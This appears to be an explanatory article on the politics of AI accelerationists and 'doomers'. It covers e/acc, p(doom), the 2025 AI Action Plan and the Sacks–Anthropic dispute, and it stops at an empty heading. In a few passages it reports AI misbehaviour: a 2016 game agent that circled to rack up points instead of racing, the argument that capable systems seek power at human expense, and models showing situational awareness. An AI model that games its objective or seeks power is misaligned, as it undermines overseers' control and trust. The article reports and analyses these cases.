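# Accelerationists and Doomers in the Politics of AI

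## What do "accelerationist" and "doomer" mean, and where did the words come from?

"Accelerationist" and "doomer" name the two sides in a dispute over how fast companies should build artificial intelligence, and who should restrain them. An accelerationist wants advanced AI built and deployed as fast as possible, with few legal limits. A doomer, in the narrow sense, warns that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. People also use "doomer" much more loosely, for anyone who wants the government to regulate AI or fears that AI will destroy jobs. Some people call themselves accelerationists, but "doomer" is mostly an insult.

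Both words took on their present meaning in arguments among programmers, investors and researchers, mostly online and mostly between 2022 and 2024. Many of those people run, fund or criticize the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politicians started using the words later. By 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was using "doomer" against critics of the industry.

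### "Accelerationism" before AI politics, 1972 to 2021

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that revolutionaries might push the world market further instead of withdrawing from it, and so "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land and a circle of colleagues and students at the University of Warwick built an outlook on that suggestion. Land believed that capitalism had its own direction, which nobody controlled, and that it would end in a technological singularity, when machine intelligence would overtake humanity and do away with it. The Warwick circle wrote about this prospect in a tone closer to celebration than alarm.

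The name came later, from a critic. Benjamin Noys, a British theorist, popularized "accelerationism" in a 2010 book that took issue with this line of thought, and only then did some of its sympathizers adopt the word. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams became the best-known left accelerationists. They wanted to keep the technology that capitalism had produced, automation above all, and use it to get beyond capitalism. Land went the other way and came to prefer states run by chief executives to democracies. (Far-right extremists who hope that violence will hasten the collapse of society also call themselves accelerationists. They share the word with the AI debate and nothing else of importance.)

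### Effective accelerationism, 2022 and 2023

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started as a joke among friends, or at least sounded like one. Know Your Meme dates the first posts to 31 May 2022, when a Twitter user announced a new philosophy invented "with the boys" and another user, swarthy, supplied the name. The name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that had made the risk of extinction from AI one of its main causes. A day later, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos presented e/acc as a revolt by machine-learning engineers against people who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers. Many readers were baffled, and in several of the early replies that Nadia Asparouhova collected in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, people just asked, with an expletive, what e/acc was.

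In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting with physics. Citing the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life, they argued that matter that captures and dissipates energy well tends to persist and spread. In their view, evolution is one case of this, because organisms that replicate well use more energy. Intelligence is a faster case, because it finds new resources without waiting for generations of selection. Companies and states behave like larger organisms, and capitalism is also a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever companies and states use them best. They concluded that people should follow "the will of the universe" and help speed up the process.

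Jezos and bayeslord's case against regulation depends less on physics. They argued that a regulator works from a crude model of a system too complicated to control, and that a rule binding everyone makes everyone more alike. They said this loss of variety slows civilization's adaptation, appealing to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much its members differ in fitness.

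In a comment under the notes, a reader shows the weak point of the physics argument with the example of a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe favors returning her nutrients to the soil. Nobody has a reason to help an outcome along just because the universe favors it. The argument about variety survives this objection, but it assumes that failures are local. Selection improves a population when some members fail and the rest carry on, but not when one failure wipes out the whole population. The central disagreement between e/acc and the people it opposes is whether AI could cause a failure of that kind.

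Jezos and bayeslord openly professed no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expected intelligence to move to other materials so that it could spread to the stars. Later allies preferred to leave this out. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. By then the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

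Andreessen mattered most, because he had money and a large audience. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) declared a belief in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He credited Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" and put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". But while Land thought the machine would leave humanity behind, Andreessen insisted that it "works for us".

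Andreessen argued in the manifesto that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, so slowing it down costs lives. He called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". This argument holds only if the deaths that AI itself might cause are too few or too unlikely to count, which he did not try to show in the manifesto. He put "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he called a campaign of demoralization against technology, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

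Andreessen also maintained that techno-optimism was "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", open to people on the left and right. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's text supports Meyer, because it opposes a universal basic income and lists socialism, central planning and bureaucracy among its enemies.

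### "Doomer", from peak oil to the pause letter

"Doomer" has been used online for longer. The word researcher Barry Popik found it in use from February 2005 on a message board about peak oil, the theory that world oil production was about to go into permanent decline. One member sorted the board's leading posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, and described the doomers as those who thought it was "all over for the human race". Some were content with the name, and a post that August was titled "Being a happy doomer". Others thought it didn't fit. In March one member had told another that he couldn't be a doomer, because nobody who believed that all effort was futile would bother to write a book and hundreds of posts.

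The word then spread to other kinds of despair. In 2018 users of the forum 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had given up on life, and in 2019 commentators applied the word to people who thought it too late to stop catastrophic climate change. In all these uses a doomer was a fatalist, but most of the people called doomers in AI think that catastrophe is possible and avoidable. They work to get others to avoid it, so the objection from the peak-oil board fits them even better than it fitted its original target.

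The terms became prominent because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark. The letter asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP. The labs did not pause, but the letter brought the fear of human extinction out of specialist forums and into television interviews and politicians' offices.

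A counterattack came within three months and used the word "doomer", which followers of e/acc already applied, along with "decel", to anyone who wanted to slow down. In June 2023 Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, reported as an attack on "doomers". In its central charge, which has outlasted the letter, Andreessen divided the people who call for AI rules into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States: believers who wanted alcohol banned, and criminals who sold it once it was. As SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him, the Baptists are "naive ideologues", the Bootleggers are "cynical operators", and the Bootleggers win. The result is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their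 own advantage.

The charge is about who profits from a rule, so it can be true whether or not the danger is real. Andreessen's critics could grant that large companies would like rules that small rivals cannot afford, and still want the rules. In practice, people mixed the question of who profits with the question of whether AI is dangerous. By November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* said that the doomers might be sincere but that others were exploiting them.

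### p(doom)

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their P(doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The notation seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, and it became widely known in 2023.

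The estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, puts the figure above 95%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said 25% in September 2025. Musk has said 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who has long dismissed such fears, said less than 0.01%, and Andreessen said zero. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for the next hundred years was 5%, but a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%.

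These figures are less comparable than they look. Some people have a century in mind and others a decade, and "doom" may or may not include outcomes that leave humanity alive. Some people also assume that very powerful AI will exist, while others allow for the chance that it won't. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave about 20% in July 2023. He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within ten years and a greater than 50% chance that, if it did, AI or its users would turn it against humanity on a large scale. If Bengio had given only the second probability, his p(doom) would have more than doubled with no change in his beliefs.

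There is also no agreed probability of catastrophe at which a person becomes a doomer. Some reserve the word for people who put it above about 80%, or for the circle around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Others apply it to anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about, even if they put the probability at only 5%. By that looser standard, at least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey were doomers.

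### Who accepts the names

Verdon, Andreessen and Tan adopted the label "accelerationist" themselves, though other people now stretch it to cover executives and officials who never joined e/acc and just want fewer rules. Almost nobody of comparable standing has adopted "doomer". A few writers and podcasters half-jokingly call themselves doomers, and journalists sympathetic to people worried about AI use the word as shorthand. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely introduced his interviews with Bengio and others by describing AI doomers as a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts.

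Amodei is the clearest example of someone who rejects the "doomer" label. Fortune (2025) reported that he told an interviewer, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer." He also called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. The article traced that claim to figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. AFP's guide of September 2026 still names Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry.

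Amodei resents the label "doomer", but in January 2026 he applied it to people more worried about AI than he is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defined "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He blamed sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, welcomed much of the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but thought that some of its descriptions of the more worried side's views amounted to "a clear strawman". Mowshowitz puts his own p(doom) at 70%, which is high but well short of inevitable.

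### Four claims under one word

The word "doomer" lumps together at least four positions, none of which implies another: that AI may escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, that people will use AI to kill on that scale, that AI will cause mass unemployment, and that the government should regulate it.

The usual argument for loss of control is that developers train an AI system to reach many different goals, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. A capable system may therefore learn to seek power in general, and to do so at human expense. Yudkowsky and others with similar views think this is close to certain. Amodei replied that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that real models pick up a jumble of humanlike traits instead of a single fixed goal. He still takes the danger seriously, on the weaker argument that AI systems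 already behave in strange ways nobody intended, that some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive, and that in a powerful enough system it could be fatal, whatever its cause.

Misuse can happen even when an AI does what its user tells it. The user might be a terrorist who wants a biological weapon or a ruler who wants to crush all opposition. This fear can conflict with the fear of losing control, because a perfectly obedient system would reassure people who fear losing control of AI but worry those who fear the person giving the orders.

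AI could cause mass unemployment even if it works as advertised and nobody misuses it. Andreessen (2023) gave this fear its own heading in the June essay, separate from the questions of whether AI will kill us all or ruin our society. He answered it again in the manifesto with the economic principle of comparative advantage, arguing that there will always be work for people because even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The principle shows that trade remains worthwhile but not how much the work will pay, and most people who fear for their jobs are thinking about wages.

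People want AI regulated for many reasons, some of which have nothing to do with catastrophe. They need not believe that today's AI is dangerous. In November 2024 Amodei told a conference that current models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, Fortune (2024) reported. His company had nonetheless backed a California AI safety bill that year, which the governor vetoed. People also want different remedies. Someone who fears loss of control may ask for a pause, or for pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public may use it. Those measures would not do much for a worker whose employer has bought a model that passed every test.

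### Four terms from American politics

Amodei wrote in the same essay that a backlash against the alarm of 2023 was bound to leave the issue "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". Polarization means that opinion divides into two opposed camps. In the United States the camps are usually the two parties, so you can tell what people think from how they vote. A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally, though the dispute can still be bitter. If 85% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans favored an AI bill, opinion would be polarized along party lines. If 55% of one party and 50% of the other favored it, the issue would be cross-cutting, and a majority for the bill would have to come from both parties.

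Preemption is a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Congress has this power because the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. Congress can replace state rules with a strict or weak national standard, or it can block state rules and put nothing in their place. People who say they want "one national rule" for AI may therefore want very different things.

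A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money from people, companies and unions and spend without limit to help elect or defeat candidates, but it can't give candidates money or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary political action committee can give to candidates directly, but can accept only $5,000 a year from any one donor. According to eNCA, Andreessen and his allies put large sums into political committees that support lawmakers of both parties who favor AI growth, and Anthropic leads an effort to match them.

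## How did "doomer" become a word of government in 2025?

The Trump administration argued against AI "doomers" before it used the word. Vice President JD Vance made the argument in Paris in February 2025, and David Sacks used the word in Washington four months later. By the end of the year, Sacks had blamed doomers for state AI bills and public distrust of AI, and had accused Anthropic of spreading fear for profit.

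### Who used the word

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, one of a series of meetings between governments that had begun in Britain in 2023 with AI safety as its theme. He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", a phrase common among free-market think tanks like R Street, which means that people should be able to try out a technology without first asking a regulator.

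In December 2024, Trump picked Sacks, a venture capitalist and a host of the *All-In* podcast, to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. In June 2025, Sacks told executives at the AWS Summit, a conference run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, that they were "losing this perception battle" to "AI doomerism" and urged them to organize and speak up for their industry. CIO Dive reported that he also said a "doomer cult, or mentality" had captured many people's minds. He used the word in its loosest sense, giving as his example the 1,000 or so AI bills then before state legislatures.

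On 9 August Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", which Axios covered in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. In November he wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a play on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he worried that a "fit of pessimism" could lose America the AI race and spoke of a "self-inflicted injury". *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) described this as an attack on the "doomer mindset", but that phrase was Bove's, and in the remarks quoted Sacks talked only about pessimism.

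"Doomer" was therefore mostly one official's word, which he used at a conference and on social media. It does not appear in the AI Action Plan, the administration's main policy document of that year, although Sacks helped write the plan.

### The case for acceleration

Sacks and Vance had arguments for speed that did not rely on insults. The first was competition with China. The White House described a race for "global dominance" in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the most, economically and militarily. At the AWS Summit, Sacks said China was only three to six months behind. He saw DeepSeek's release of R1 that January as an important moment. R1 was a cheap Chinese model that rivaled the best American ones. If the lead is that short, a rule that delays American companies by six months could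 erase it.

Sacks measured success in this race by market share. If Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, had 80% of the world market in five years, he said, "that means we lost". A race for customers has no end, so a country that loses ground one year can recover it the next. Many people worried about AI have a different race in mind, in which the first to build superintelligence might never have to compete again.

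People can also accept the race but disagree about how to win it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) argued that the real danger to the American lead was selling China advanced chips it cannot make itself, not a state law that applied only to the largest companies.

In the August post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks also argued that competition keeps AI safe. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, he wrote, so none could dictate terms to everyone else. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, gave customers an alternative with 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI instead of one dominant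 machine. On this view, regulation that drives out some competitors makes AI more dangerous.

The administration also pointed to the gains it expected from AI. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said it would make workers more productive but "never replace human beings". He also expected it to make doctors and nurses better at treating disease. The White House's Action Plan promised new drugs and materials and described "nearly limitless potential in biology". Sacks estimated that AI would add 4 to 5% to GDP growth.

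That estimate is high. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's baseline was a contribution of a fraction of a percentage point. The bank's economists also sketched two extreme scenarios, one in which machines end scarcity and one in which they cause human extinction. The size of the gain determines how much a delay would cost. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 4% is worth more than $1 trillion a year, while a third of a percent is worth about $100 billion.

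Vance also argued that rules hurt small firms most. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, under which he said small companies face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines. Some had blocked European users. The reasoning is that many compliance costs are fixed. A $1 million yearly audit would take 10% of the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% for a company that earns $10 billion. Fifty different sets of state rules would multiply the problem. At Davos, Sacks asked his audience to imagine "1,200 different AI laws in the states". In June, though, he had been counting bills, most of which never become law.

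The last argument was about speech. Vance complained in Paris that AI image generators had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He took this as a sign that companies and governments were using AI to push a social agenda. Sacks thought the most likely AI dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power" in which safety teams become censors. He pointed to the Twitter Files, internal documents about content moderation that journalists published after Elon Musk bought the company. He feared what a government could do with a few obedient AI companies, and to someone with that fear, a powerful AI regulator looks like part of the danger.

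### The AI Action Plan

Trump signed an executive order three days after taking office that gave officials 180 days to write the plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. Sacks produced it with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. They launched it on 23 July 2025 at a live recording of Sacks's podcast. Vance told the crowd that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death" they should blame their own leaders, and Sacks called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable".

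Most of the plan's roughly 90 recommendations follow from the case for acceleration. The White House told agencies to find and repeal federal regulations that hinder AI and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under President Biden. To speed up construction, it proposed exempting data centers from some environmental reviews and opening federal land to them. It also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software to win customers away from China. The plan encouraged open models and promised money for automated laboratories.

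Shortly after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, the White House took a less direct approach to the states in the plan. It asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding, and to give less where the rules might make the money less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but left agencies a lot of room to decide which laws were prudent. Trump went further against state laws with an executive order that December.

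The section on free speech is in some tension with the fear behind it. The White House wanted federal agencies to buy AI models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from the government's guide to managing AI risk. The purchasing rule lets officials decide which models count as objective, and the federal government is a very large customer. It is not censorship in the ordinary sense, because developers can still sell any model to everyone else.

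The plan also contains measures supported by many people Sacks would call doomers. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and proposed research on how to interpret and control them. It assigned the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers on testing whether frontier models could help carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also proposed requiring all institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing that requirement rather than relying on promises.

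In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised the plan's provisions on infrastructure and safety testing, but also asked for strict export controls on chips and transparency standards for AI developers. The disagreement was fairly narrow, considering what Sacks wrote about the company three months later.

### Were the "doomer narratives" wrong?

The "rapid take-off" narrative, which Sacks declared wrong in August 2025, holds that an AI model becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved model does the next round of research faster, and so on, until the lab that owns it has a "godlike superintelligence" and everyone else is far behind. Even a small lead could then be decisive. If AI capability doubles every year, a lab that is three months ahead of another has a model about 19% better. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, the same lead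 makes its model eight times as good.

Sacks said that the opposite was happening. The leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, the companies kept overtaking one another with each release, and the models were becoming specialized. He also said that models were "still at zero" at setting their own goals, and that people had to prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process many times. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks).

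He was right about the competition. According to the Marginal Revolution post that endorsed him, OpenAI's new GPT-5 model was good but gave no support to the more extreme predictions, whether destructive or utopian. The evidence on jobs was less clear. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". These figures depend on the reasons employers give, and an employer may prefer to blame technology for cuts it would have made anyway.

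Sacks inferred too much from the competition between labs. If the labs are still overtaking one another, no lab has taken off yet. But people who expect a take-off think it will start only when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and they expect ordinary competition until then. The evidence of August 2025 was therefore as consistent with a later take-off as with none. Sacks partly conceded this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

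Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a more exact account two months later. He said that the labs had "AI that improves bits of the next AI", not self-improving AI. By his account, AI had only slightly sped up programmers a couple of years earlier, and a couple of years before that it had been useless for this work. Anthropic sells these systems, but others could check the trend he described.

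The trend continued, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research. Models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sacks's description of models that need constant prompting and checking is now the least accurate part of his argument, while his point about competition remains much more accurate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available, the best Chinese open models are some months behind, and no developer has a commanding lead. In August 2025 AI could not yet do much of the work of building AI, but that ability now partly exists.

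Sacks also wrote of "narratives" in the plural, but his evidence of competition is a good answer to only one of them, the fear of a single ruler. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon as easily in a world with five leading labs as in a world with one. A system could also escape its developers' control in either world, and if five companies are racing, each has a reason to spend less time checking a model before releasing it.

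### The quarrel with Anthropic

In 2023 Andreessen divided people who called for AI rules into naive believers and cynical profiteers. In the autumn of 2025 Sacks attacked both groups, starting with the supposed profiteers.

Vance had said earlier, in Paris, that the people who demand regulation most aggressively very often already have an advantage in the market. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture, which rests on the argument that regulation hurts small firms most. On this view, warning the public about danger is a way for incumbents to get such rules passed.

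Sacks was responding to Clark's essay, the text of a speech at a conference in Berkeley, published on 13 October 2025. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but when we turn on the light, he said, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said that signs of "situational awareness" had jumped in Anthropic's latest model, which sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool. He also recalled an AI that he and Amodei had studied at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. Clark called himself an optimist about the technology and also "deeply afraid".

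The next day Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

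The quarrel then became one about loyalty. Lee (2025) suggested in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, that the company was suffering for its principles. Sacks replied that Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

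Amodei published the company's formal reply on 21 October. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols and exempts every company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He pointed out that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but thought that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He cited a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic's praise for the Action Plan to answer the charge of disloyalty. He also quoted Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the aim should be to get more of the good and less of the bad.

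The exemption is the best evidence in the dispute because it concerns the law's effects, not anyone's motives. The law exempts almost every startup, so it is a poor way to crush them. Sacks could answer that regulatory capture can also favor one large company over another, if publishing safety protocols costs Anthropic less than it costs a rival that never wrote any, or that a light law leads to a stricter one. Those suspicions are reasonable, but they concern other large companies and future laws, and he had accused Anthropic of damaging startups now. He also blamed that one company for a "frenzy" of about a thousand bills.

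The strongest support for Sacks's reading is in Clark's own speech. He said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that people should have policies ready for it. A suspicious reader will see a strategy in this, but he called for the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data about jobs and mental health and to publish details about misaligned systems. Disclosure costs companies something, but much less than a license or an audit, so requiring it gives incumbents only weak protection from competitors.

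Both sides also had something to gain from the policy they preferred. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so it was becoming the kind of incumbent that Vance had warned about. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in startups, though Lichtenberg reported that it had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Musk's xAI when Sacks began advising the White House.

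The argument continued after Sacks left government. By August 2026 the former AI czar was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. Amodei defended his company's views on regulation and risk in a long post on X, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

### The $1 billion campaign

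In November 2025 Sacks argued that Americans distrust AI because a network of wealthy donors has paid to make them distrust it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put the total at more than $1 billion. By far the largest share came from Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy.

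The money is real, and it comes from a small group. But Weiss-Blatt counted everything the donors gave to study or reduce the risk, and Sacks called it "propaganda money". The hundreds of groups on her map include university laboratories as well as campaigners. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. It told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" along with some unprecedented risks, a more hopeful view than "doomer" suggests. The $1 billion total does not separate advertising, lobbying and advocacy from research, so it does not show how much the donors spent on persuasion.

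A figure for the industry is just as hard to find. Companies that lobby the federal government have to report what they spend, but they give one total for all subjects, so a large technology company's figure mixes AI with taxes, antitrust and privacy. The reports also leave out advertising and donations to super PACs. Comparing the donors' $1 billion with the industry's reported lobbying would mean comparing years of grants, many of them for research, with one year of lobbying on all subjects.

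The money available to each side allows a rougher comparison. Clark said that the frontier labs had spent tens of billions of dollars in 2025 on infrastructure for training AI, and that he expected hundreds of billions the next year. That money was not for lobbying, but an industry of that size could outspend the donors many times over if it chose to. If the industry was losing the "perception battle", a lack of money was not the reason.

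As evidence that the campaign had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI would do more good than harm. The survey doesn't show what caused the gap. At Davos two months later, Sacks said that optimism was lower "in Western countries" generally, which suggests that the causes go beyond a handful of American donors.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, raised a different objection with Roytburg. He said that most people who worry about AI are thinking of cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors talk about extinction. Adelstein sympathizes with the donors and offered no data, but his point suggests a better test than the one Sacks used. If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, the fears Americans mention most should be the ones the donors paid to spread.

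## Which politicians are called doomers, and what do they ask for?

When David Sacks complained about doomers in 2025, he meant a network of donors, one company and about a thousand state bills. Used that loosely, the word covers many politicians. The ones who fit it best are Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar, Senator Josh Hawley, the broadcaster and former White House adviser Steve Bannon, the state legislators Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, and Mike Rogers, who ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2026. None of them campaigns as a doomer. They come from both parties and don't all fear the same thing. Their demands range from requiring companies to report serious accidents within days to a measure that carries a penalty of 20 years in prison.

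### Seven politicians

Sanders, the Vermont independent, has long treated AI as a jobs issue. In a CNN interview reported in Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, he asked what workers would do "when people have no jobs". By September 2026 he was also warning of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That year he proposed a moratorium on new data centers, a national wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and a ban on superintelligence.

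Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the ban with Sanders. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes him as saying earlier in the year that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists". An AI populist objects mainly to the power of AI companies over workers, towns and families. Casar's own objection was that AI would turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and leave millions of Americans poorer and less safe.

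Hawley, a Missouri Republican who also fought the attempts to block state AI laws, told a conservative conference in September 2025 that Americanism could not coexist with the "transhumanist revolution" he saw in Silicon Valley. That month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much calmer bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its opening section describes AI as presenting "both opportunities and significant risks". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that a year later Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", a phrase Andreessen had put first on his 2023 list of demoralizing ideas.

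Bannon holds no office, but many of Trump's most committed supporters listen to his *War Room* show. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI would "eviscerate" entry-level office jobs for people under 30 and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. He has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence. He and Sanders have both campaigned against data centers, and in September 2026 they attended the same conference on AI.

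Wiener and Bores have asked for less than Sanders or Bannon but have got more of it into law. Wiener wrote California's two main AI safety bills while representing San Francisco in the state Senate. Bores, a New York assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, wrote that state's RAISE Act, and a super PAC funded by AI investors made him its first target when he ran for Congress. The bills deal with disasters that kill many people or cause enormous damage, so "doomer" fits their subject, but it fits their remedies badly because they mostly require companies to write down what they are doing about the danger.

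Rogers, a Trump ally in a swing state, was the last to take up the subject. He said in September 2026 that a new warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. He lost in November. If "doomer" covers anyone who wants to slow down, the label is broad enough to include Rogers, who was agreeing with the chief executive of a leading AI company.

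### The case they make

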